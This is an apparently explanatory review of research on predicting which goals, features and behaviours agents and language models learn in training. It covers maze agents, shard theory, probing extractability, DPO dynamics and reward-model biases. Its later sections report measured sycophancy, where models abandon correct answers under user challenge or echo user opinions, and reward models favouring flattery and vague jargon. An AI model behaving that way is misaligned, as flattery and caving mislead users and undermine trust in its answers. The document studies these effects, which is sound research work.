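Rare outcomes are harder to forecast. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If an outcome occurs in one run out of 500, 100 runs have only an 18% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500 runs. Developers cannot retrain a frontier model that many times, so they would still need to test the finished model even if a forecast gave accurate probabilities.

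### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young tested whether they could predict an agent's goals from its whole training history. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second objects, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

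They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, which included colors and shapes that had never been goals. To summarize the choices, they gave every object an Elo score, a rating originally devised for chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

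When one object scores 400 points higher than another, the agent chooses it about 91% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs with a clear preference. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between most of these objects. A feature's score is the average score of all the objects that have it.

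After one stage of training, shape usually influenced an agent's choices more than color did. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the least. Early goals persisted. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. Nothing in the second stage penalized seeking them, so this doesn't show that the first goal was hard to remove.

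When two successive goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new feature less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This pattern held on average across all two-stage agents.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this result. Suppose that color and shape are equally salient and each stage continues until the goal's total strength is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a strength of 0.5 each. When the goal changes to a red cross, red already has a strength of 0.5, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally. Red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, red and cross would each have reached 0.5. In both cases, diamond stays at 0.5 because it is absent from the second stage.

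This matches partial blocking. Kamin's rats first learned about a noise by itself, whereas these agents first encountered red together with a shape, so red had only part of the total strength when the cross appeared. Brown and Young compared agents with equal amounts of earlier training, so a general loss of the ability to learn is an unlikely explanation. But like the rats' responses, the agents' choices don't show whether they learned little about the cross or learned about it without acting on it. Researchers could test this by training the agents to stop seeking red and checking whether they then seek crosses.

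### Forecasting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's forecasting method, called latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. It has four steps:

1. Score each object as v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and S is a matrix that represents how salient the features are and how learning about one affects the others.
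2. Predict the choice between objects a and b. The probability of choosing a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 represents reaching neither.
3. Simulate each training stage with 100 steps of gradient ascent on p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. The next stage starts from the final values of w.
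4. Compare the predictions with real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

If the goal is the only object in the maze, each simulated step changes w in proportion to:

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Learning stops when the goal's score reaches 1/τ. If S contains only a salience for each feature and no influence between features, the final values are the same as under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with 1/τ in place of λ. With the full matrix, training on one feature can also change the value of an absent one. With the fitted parameters, the value of a cross after training on a red cross is 0.28 if the first goal was a red diamond and 1.55 if it was a blue diamond.

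Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters to 298 agents, including 190 whose training mazes also contained an unrewarded object. They measured error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones.

| Forecasting method | Error on agents left out of the fitting | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
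| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No influence between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last column is the best evidence for forecasting because the method estimated the salience of features from agents with one goal, then predicted the behavior of agents with two successive goals.

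The method identified the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference, when tested on the same agents used to fit it. The version that ignored order scored 87%, and the one that used only the last stage scored 77%, so knowing all of the goals mattered much more than knowing their order. Order did affect individual agents whose two goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Averaging over many sequences reduces the seed's influence on their general findings, but it cannot show how much a particular agent would change if retrained. They also tested only one network design and one kind of task.

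### Measuring salience in advance

Color influenced agents more than shape in Langosco and colleagues' maze, but the reverse was true in Brown and Young's. The images may explain part of the difference. The lines in the earlier maze were often only a few pixels in size or missing, while Brown and Young drew each object in a 16 × 16 pixel square. The studies also used different networks, colors and shapes.

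In the later study, too, agents did not always prefer shape to color. In the fitted model, the strength of the cross was 8.9, compared with 6.1 for the ring and plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Consistent with these strengths, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

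A general rule such as "color is more salient than shape" is a poor basis for a forecast because salience depends on the particular color and shape, how they appear in the input, and the network that processes them. Researchers would need to measure salience with the same kind of network and images as the agent they are forecasting. They would also need to train agents from several seeds and examine each one separately, because opposite preferences can cancel out in an average.

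### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, a broader account of how learners acquire values. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research program, aims to explain how a history of reinforcement leads to those values. According to the theory, reward strengthens whatever computations helped produce the behavior just before it. A baby that happens to taste a round red lollipop, for instance, becomes more likely to reach for bright red disks. Over time, this produces many "shards" that each influence behavior in certain situations. A simple agent should therefore acquire several proxies for reward instead of one overall goal.

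Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found some support for this in one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. During training, the cheese had always been in the top right region of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. They predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including how far away the cheese was, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and could often redirect the agent by changing a single value in one of them. So the agent had learned about the cheese, even though it sometimes went to the corner instead. Turner is an author of both this study and the theory.

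Brown and Young's forecasts support the claim that values depend predictably on the history of reinforcement. However, their method also requires knowing how salient each feature is to the network. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic learned different proxies from the same rewards, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents acquired different preferences from the same training procedure. Knowing what earned reward is therefore not enough to predict an agent's values.

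Critics raise a similar objection about people. Twin studies suggest that genes influence some human values, and a dog raised like a child would not acquire a child's values. People also learn values from others and can override habits through deliberate planning, which a theory based mainly on reinforcement does not easily explain. Other critics argue that the theory does not adequately explain how a collection of shards becomes a coherent agent. The overview acknowledges that the theory cannot readily explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age, and says the program will probably not succeed.

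## Features a pretrained language model already represents

A network with random weights has to build every feature from its input, so how easily it learns a feature depends mostly on the input, as with availability. A pretrained language model already represents many features of text, so it may need only a few examples to connect one of them to a new task, even if that feature would take a very long time to learn from scratch. Forecasting what a pretrained model will learn first therefore requires measuring what it already represents.

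A model can represent a feature without using it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, a language model from 2018. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, this shortcut was right for 90% of the pairs with such overlap. Yet other researchers could extract who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

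A theory of very simple networks suggests why the features a model already has get a head start. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyzed linear networks in which each input feature has its own path to the output, with one weight in each of two layers. Many combinations of features can fit the fine-tuning data, and the network settles on the one with the lowest total cost. It follows from their cost formula that two equally large features that always occur together in fine-tuning share the work in proportion to:

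κ = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

Here β is the weight that the feature had after pretraining, c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, λ compares the sizes of the two layers, and γ is the size of the new output weights at the start of fine-tuning. Suppose c is 0.01 and λ and γ are zero. A feature with β = 1 has κ = 2.02, and a feature that pretraining never used has κ = 0.04, so the first gets 98% of the total weight. This is overshadowing, in which pretraining has made the first feature more salient. The advantage depends on the starting weights, though. If γ were 3, the first feature would get 55%.

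### Measuring extractability

Researchers usually test whether a model represents a feature by training a probe, a classifier that detects the feature from the model's internal activations. A probe's final accuracy is a poor measure of how easily it learned to detect the feature, because two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different numbers of examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

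Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have 1,000 sentences, but only the sender knows which ones contain the feature. The sender transmits the first 100 labels at a cost of one bit each. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to predict the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, transmitting that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. They retrain the probe after each block. The total number of bits is the minimum description length, or MDL, and a lower MDL means that the feature is easier to extract. In this invented example, the spurious feature is easier than the target (the intended feature):

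| Labels | Bits per label, spurious feature | Total bits | Bits per label, target feature | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 | 90 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.10 | 60 |
| All | | 136 | | 340 |

Relative extractability is the minimum description length (MDL) of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature, here 136/340 = 0.4. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one. Lovering and colleagues updated the whole model while training the probe, so their MDL measures how quickly the model learns each feature separately.

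The other quantity in their forecast is evidence against the spurious feature, which is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature but not the target. They sorted examples into four groups: those with both features, neither, only the spurious one, or only the target. The training data never include the last group. If the evidence is 1%, a model that follows the spurious feature gets 99% of the training examples right.

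### Supervised fine-tuning

Lovering and colleagues tested the forecast by fine-tuning models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the target feature was whether a word like "ever" appears in a context that allows it, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contains a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the spurious one and is ungrammatical. They tested 20 such pairs of features and varied the evidence from 0% to 50% of the data.

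Lovering and colleagues then compared relative extractability with each model's average test score across all levels of evidence, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, all models from 2018 or 2019. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to rely on it even if the two always occurred together in training. When the target was much harder to extract, models needed far more examples in which the two did not occur together before they relied on it. The models could learn either feature by itself, so they failed to use the harder one because the easier one was present.

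The ratio was not always the best predictor. Lovering and colleagues also correlated the test scores with the difference between the two MDLs and with each MDL separately:

| Model | Ratio | Difference | MDL of target | MDL of spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
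| LSTM with GloVe | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

For T5, the difficulty of the target feature alone predicted the results better than any comparison with the difficulty of the spurious feature, which only weakly supports the idea that the two features compete. For RoBERTa, the difficulty of the spurious feature mattered much more. The last row shows an older kind of network that starts with pretrained representations of single words but not of sentences. It learned only 11 of the 20 tasks, and most of those only when half the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

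These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues note that they do not establish that extractability causes reliance. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closer to establishing causation because it changed extractability directly. It studied how well models generalize across languages when the language of a text is a feature they can learn. Writing one language in lowercase and the other in capitals made the language easier to identify. With the same examples and character-by-character input, models generalized better when both languages were in lowercase.

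### Reinforcement learning with GPT-2

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated this design with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They added or changed a few characters in the beginnings of movie reviews to create the two features, then gave these beginnings to GPT-2. GPT-2 earned reward for continuing with positive text if the target feature was present and negative text if it was not. A separate model scored the sentiment.

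The last column below shows how much of the training data had to contradict the spurious feature before GPT-2 earned high reward on prompts with only that feature.

| Target | Spurious feature | MDL(spurious)/MDL(target) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 171/907 = 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 117/207 = 0.57 | 5% |
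| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113/174 = 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign (second if both signs appear) | Hash sign | 169/127 = 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign (first if both signs appear) | Hash sign | 169/107 = 1.58 | None |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 897/159 = 5.64 | None |

In a training set of 24,576 prompts, 1% is about 250 contrary examples and 5% is about 1,230. When no training prompt separated the features, the average reward on prompts that did separate them rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues found the same trend with a larger version of GPT-2 and in a second set of tasks about toxic text.

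The six tasks are a small sample, and they are not all independent. The first and last rows use the same two features with the roles reversed. Without contrary evidence, their training prompts are the same kind, so a tendency to follow the hyphen counts as a failure in one task and a success in the other. The ratios of 0.57 and 0.65 each have an uncertainty of 0.05, so the order of those two tasks is uncertain.

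GPT-2 did not reliably learn the target feature when given more evidence against the spurious one. On prompts with only the target feature, reward rose clearly with evidence only in the ratings task. GPT-2 may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt it was trained on, which would not determine its response to the fourth kind.

In the task with the hardest target, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at high levels of evidence. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. When half of the prompts have only the spurious feature, a quarter of all prompts call for positive text, so this policy is right 75% of the time. It also earns high reward on every prompt with only the spurious feature. The 50% in the table therefore probably marks the point where GPT-2 stopped following the hyphen, not where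 it learned to count spaces.

Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. They argue that developers would do the same, but this choice limits the results to the more successful runs. Each experiment had one target and one spurious feature, whereas real preference data contain many of both.

### Behaviors the model already produces

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from answers it writes, so detecting a feature may not be enough. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular movie quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. The limit applied only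 to all-or-nothing rewards. When models received partial credit for getting closer, they could learn behaviors they had almost never produced.

Training can instill a spurious behavior that the model often produces before an intended one that it rarely produces, even if the model represents the features behind both equally well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during a short training run. The features that grew stronger as reward rose mostly represented paragraph breaks, formatting and boundaries between reasoning steps. On two sets of math problems, models trained this way became much better at giving answers in the required format, but their accuracy under more lenient marking changed only modestly.

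### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated Lovering and colleagues' or Cruz and colleagues' experiments on a large recent model. The closest test is in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), which covers eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Mehri and Schütze took 70 relations from the models' pretraining data, such as the continent of a city, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the cities without explaining the rule, then tested it on the others. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" can get Munich right only by using what it already represents about the two cities.

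Before fine-tuning, the study measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's representation of each city. Within each model, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with performance on the new cities. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers and examples, how common the names are in pretraining text, and how well the model could state the original facts. The ability to state the facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74 before any controls.

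This is strong evidence that extractability before fine-tuning predicts what fine-tuning teaches, but no spurious feature competed with the original relation. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested such competition in tasks including math and answering questions about documents. It compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related method when 10% or 90% of the data contained a spurious pattern. More spurious data often, but not always, made models worse, and no method was best across all tasks.

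Other results show that how easily a feature can be extracted from a model can differ from how much the model relies on it. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) found that stylistic features such as word length and punctuation were equally easy to extract from models whose performance differed fourfold. The performance gap probably came from how the models used the features. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that methods meant to reduce a bias can make it easier to extract. So although probing a model before training may give a useful forecast, probing it afterwards is a poor test of what the model relies on.

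### Whether pretraining and scale favor the intended feature

Pretraining could make the intended feature as easy to use as a superficial one. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) explains how this might happen in models like BERT, which learn to fill in missing words. Suppose a particular word is a spurious feature and the rest of the sentence determines the label. To fill in that word, the model has to estimate its probability from the rest of the sentence. Chiang proved that a perfect estimate is at least as informative about the label as the word itself and about as easy to learn from, so the model gains an easy feature that depends on the context.

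In a small artificial test with a strong spurious feature, this kind of pretraining cut the number of steps a two-layer network needed to reach perfect accuracy from 1,953 to 857, but the pretraining made almost no difference when the spurious feature was weak. The proof covers only single words, and most current language models are trained to predict the next word instead of filling in gaps.

Some features may stop improving early in pretraining. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured MDL in models trained on different amounts of text. Most of the overall improvement came within the first 100 million words, and grammatical features improved even sooner, although the pattern varied between tasks. If a spurious feature is still easier to extract at that point, more text may not change the ratio much.

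Later training can also change which features a model prefers. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labeled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. Both versions preferred sentiment to superficial features such as length. On tasks that compared two pieces of text, the original version tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used meaning. The versions also differed in their pretraining data, and they learned the task from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that instruction training keeps a model from relying on superficial features during later fine-tuning.

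Scale alone has not stopped models from learning accidental patterns in their training data, such as short answers to questions in Malay and Indonesian. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data containing such patterns. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them, and the effect did not decline steadily with size. The paper did not report how easily each version could extract the competing features, so it is unclear whether their relative extractability changed with size.

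Murray and colleagues also followed the 8-billion-parameter model through the rest of its post-training. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the accidental patterns and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The researchers found no simple way to predict which patterns would get stronger, and suggested looking at which features the preference data favored.

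## Preference training on several behaviors at once

A preference dataset usually covers many behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests, admitting uncertainty and writing clearly. Training on each behavior changes the same parameters, so it can speed up or set back learning of the others. Im and Li (2024) worked out which behaviors direct preference optimization (DPO) favors at the start of training in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*.

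### The DPO objective

DPO adjusts a model to minimize:

L = −E[ log σ( β( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ) ]

- x is a prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.
- The difference between the two logarithms is how far training has raised the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one.
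- β sets how much a given rise counts.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all comparisons.

Let z be the quantity that σ acts on. At the start the two models are identical, so z is 0 for every pair and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Each pair pushes the model with a strength of βσ(−z), so all pairs push equally hard at first, including those the model already ranks correctly. The push weakens as the pair's odds improve. With β = 0.1, a thousandfold rise in the odds weakens it by a third.

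### Which behavior the first step favors

Im and Li simplified the problem to yes-or-no questions. Each prompt asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The right answer is "Yes" for statements that fit a behavior (the preferred statements) and "No" for the others (the rejected ones). Their derivation also assumes that training changes only the network's last layer:

1. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a vector g. The last layer stores a vector for each word, and a word's score is the dot product of its vector with g. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are therefore (w_yes − w_no)·g.
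2. Let u be the change in w_yes − w_no since the start of training. Then z is βu·g for a preferred statement and −βu·g for a rejected one.
3. All statements push equally hard on the first step. Each preferred statement pushes u toward its own g, and each rejected statement pushes u away from its own.
4. For behavior i, these pushes add up to a multiple of b_i, the mean representation of the preferred statements minus the mean representation of the rejected ones.
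5. With m behaviors and equally many statements for each, the first update is proportional to the average, b̄ = (b_1 + … + b_m)/m.

The length of b_i is the behavior's distinguishability. Unlike extractability, it ignores how much the statements vary around their averages. The first update improves the model's answers on behavior i in proportion to b̄·b_i, which Im and Li rescale into a priority level:

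P_i = (b̄·b_i) / (‖b̄‖‖b*‖)

Here b* is the longest of the b_i. The denominator is the same for every behavior, so only b̄·b_i affects the ranking. It equals the squared length of b_i plus its dot products with the other behaviors' vectors, all divided by m. A behavior therefore gets a high priority if it is easy to distinguish or if its vector points the same way as the others.

| Case | b_1 | b_2 | b̄ | P_1 | P_2 |
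|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Partly opposed | (3, 0) | (−0.5, 1) | (1.25, 0.5) | 0.93 | −0.03 |

In the first case, b̄·b_1 is 4.5 and b̄·b_2 is 0.5, so the first behavior improves nine times as fast. The second still gains as much from each of its examples as it would if trained alone. In the second case, b̄·b_2 is −0.125, so the joint step makes the model slightly worse at the second behavior, even though half of the examples teach it and b_2 is a little longer than in the first case.

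The formula covers only one step, and this setback would be brief. If all the preferred statements for each behavior share one representation and all the rejected ones share its exact opposite, the second behavior starts to improve once the push from the first has weakened by about a sixth. It still needs about 70% more examples to reach z = 1 than if it were trained alone. A highly distinguishable behavior can therefore hinder another, but only if their representations conflict.

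### Tests on persona statements

Im and Li tested the theory on Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 preferred and 500 rejected statements for each persona. They first trained the last layer of Llama-2-7B separately on each of five personas. The loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable persona, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least distinguishable, "subscribes to average utilitarianism". The order was similar when they trained all the model's parameters, and again with Mistral-7B.

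They then trained Llama-2-7B on two personas at once. For a pair with a large priority gap, "risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that", the loss fell much faster for the higher-priority persona. For a pair with a small gap, "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam", the two losses fell at similar rates. This pattern held for both last-layer and full training, and for different pairs in Mistral-7B.

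Another experiment reversed the labels. Models that had already learned a persona through DPO learned its opposite faster than the original model did. Im and Li attribute this to DPO having moved the preferred and rejected statements further apart, which made them easier to distinguish under either labeling. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, training on reversed labels undid most of the earlier training within 100 steps.

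That explanation may not hold for newer models. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder for a linear probe to separate in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They used full answers to general prompts and measured the probe's accuracy instead of the distance between averages, so the two results don't directly conflict.

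The persona experiments are good evidence that distinguishability affects learning speed, but they used models from 2023 that only had to answer yes or no, so they do not show which behaviors would appear first in free-form answers. The evidence on joint training comes from a few pairs and relies on training loss, which can fall without a change in how the model behaves elsewhere. The priority formula describes a single step with fixed representations, whereas full training also changes the representations.

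### The pull of earlier training

The priority formula has no term for how firmly a model already holds a behavior. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived one for supervised fine-tuning. Let S be the probability that the model's answer shows the desired behavior. In the simplest version of their result, a training step changes S in proportion to:

S(1 − S)(D + R)

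D = Σ p_i(a_i − n_i)

R = −S Σ a_i² + (1 − S) Σ n_i²

For each possible next word i, p_i is its frequency in the training data, a_i is its probability when the model goes on to show the behavior, and n_i is its probability when the model doesn't show it. The driving force D is positive when the training data resemble the model's desired answers more than its undesired ones. The rebound force R depends only on the model's current state and tends to reverse what the model has learned.

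The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. Suppose S is 0.9 and the undesired answers begin in ten equally common ways. If the desired answers always begin with the same word, R is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the desired answers also begin in ten equally common ways, R is only −0.08. When later training is unrelated to the behavior, D is close to zero and the rebound force can dominate.

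Huang and colleagues trained models to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its original level, however long the first stage had lasted. Likewise, a few steps on harmless data removed most of the misaligned behavior that earlier training had instilled. Models trained on safe answers with a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied answers, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions instead of unsafe answers.

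The first stage still had some effect. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had returned to its original level and trained them on safe answers again. Those with a longer first stage relearned faster. Kamin's retraining of blocked rats similarly revealed learning that the rats' responses had not shown. The results are consistent with the theory's predictions, but the experiments do not measure the two forces, which are too complex to calculate for a large model. The forces also remain untested for DPO.

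### Behaviors rare in the starting model

A behavior may also be hard to instill because the starting model almost never produces it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every desired answer earns r more reward than every other answer, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a desired answer by e^(r/β), which is about 22,000 when r = 1 and β = 0.1. A behavior with a starting probability of one in a thousand then rises to 96%, but one that starts at one in a million rises to only 2%, however long training continues.

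Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue against applying preference training to a distilled model because distillation tends to discard rare behaviors. A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. They tested this with simple models that generate points in a few clusters, rewarding points near one target cluster. Models that began with broad coverage and were distilled after preference training earned more reward and varied less between runs than models distilled beforehand, and more training did not close the gap.

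They found the same advantage with SmolLM2 language models, but that test is weaker evidence about rarity. Its reward favored the most typical text, and the model that received preference training before distillation had 360 million parameters, while the other had 135 million.

DPO does not need the model to produce the rare answer, because the dataset supplies it. Cha and Cho argue that DPO's push still vanishes when the starting model strongly favors the rejected answer. This can happen only after the first step, because z starts at 0 for every pair. If the preferred answer starts out a million times less likely than the rejected one, then by the time the two are equally likely, the pair's push has fallen to 40% of its initial strength with β = 0.1, and to 0.2% with β = 0.5. The model can then stall before it favors the preferred answer.

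### Features that share the same comparisons

Im and Li gave each behavior its own statements, but in the honesty example a single comparison can involve honesty, length, formatting and agreement, so any of these features could explain the choice. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why DPO comes to rely on a spurious feature in such data. The feature may predict the preferred answer by itself, or it may vary with the intended feature and pick up some of that feature's signal.

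In Moya and colleagues' simplified model, each feature has a weight, and the first update is proportional to the average difference between the features of preferred and rejected answers. In the honesty example, a feature's initial effect on the model's choices is therefore proportional to the product of the share of pairs that differ on it, its wins minus its losses in those pairs, and the square of the distance it creates between the two answers' representations.

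| Feature | Share of pairs that differ | Wins minus losses | Product of the two | Distance needed to match honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Length | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 times as large |
| Agreement with the user | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 2.2 times as large |
| Formatting | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.7 times as large |

Length can be learned first with only a small advantage in distance, but formatting needs a much larger one because fewer pairs differ in formatting and it predicts the raters' choices less well.

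The order can reverse later. If honesty and length are the only two behaviors and length creates three times the distance, length has more influence at first, but honesty overtakes it and ends up with a weight of 2.69, compared with 0.74 for length. Raters preferred the honest answer by 775 to 25 when it was longer and by 175 to 25 when it was shorter, which gives log-odds of 3.43 and 1.95. The final weight for honesty is half the sum of these two numbers, and the final weight for length is half their difference.

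Length also slows the learning of honesty in this model. By the time honesty overtakes length, it has taken about one and a half times as many training steps to reach that strength as it would have if all the answers had been equally long. Both parts of the hypothesis therefore hold, although the model ends up relying on honesty.

This favorable result assumes that the model can always tell which answer is honest. If it can tell in fewer than 83% of pairs, its judgment of honesty matches the raters' choices less often than length does. Length then gets the larger final weight, and more training does not change this.

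### Length, formatting and flattery in reward models

Testing these predictions would require measuring a reward model's reliance on each feature throughout its training. No published study appears to have done this for length, formatting, flattery and honesty together. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes closest for length, using a small network to estimate how reward depends on length and plotting the estimate at several training steps. These plots can show how a length bias develops, but not whether it appears before the model learns about quality.

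Measurements of finished reward models are more common. *One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward on a standard test set, including for models whose developers had tried to remove length bias. Longer answers may also be better, so these correlations alone do not show that the models are scoring answers wrongly. However, Lamparth and colleagues cite studies, from the first uses of RLHF in language models up to 2026, that found a link between length and reward not explained by quality.

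In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Length, formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

These percentages measure how often a reward model prefers a format, not how strongly. If two answers differ only in formatting, a reward model that gives lists even a tiny bonus will score the list higher every time. A preference of 89.5% therefore shows that the bonus is consistent, but the bonus could still be too small to outweigh a factual error.

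Reward models favored vague answers and jargon much more than people did, but they chose flattering answers about as often as people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A bias in one kind of preference model is therefore weak evidence that another kind has the same bias.

### When sycophancy appears in post-training

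Studies of language models offer better evidence on timing, although most compare only the ends of training stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three kinds of sycophancy in three families of open models. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, counted how often a model dropped a correct multiple-choice answer when the user challenged it. The table gives percentages for two of the families:

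| Behavior | Study | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct math or medical answer | Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
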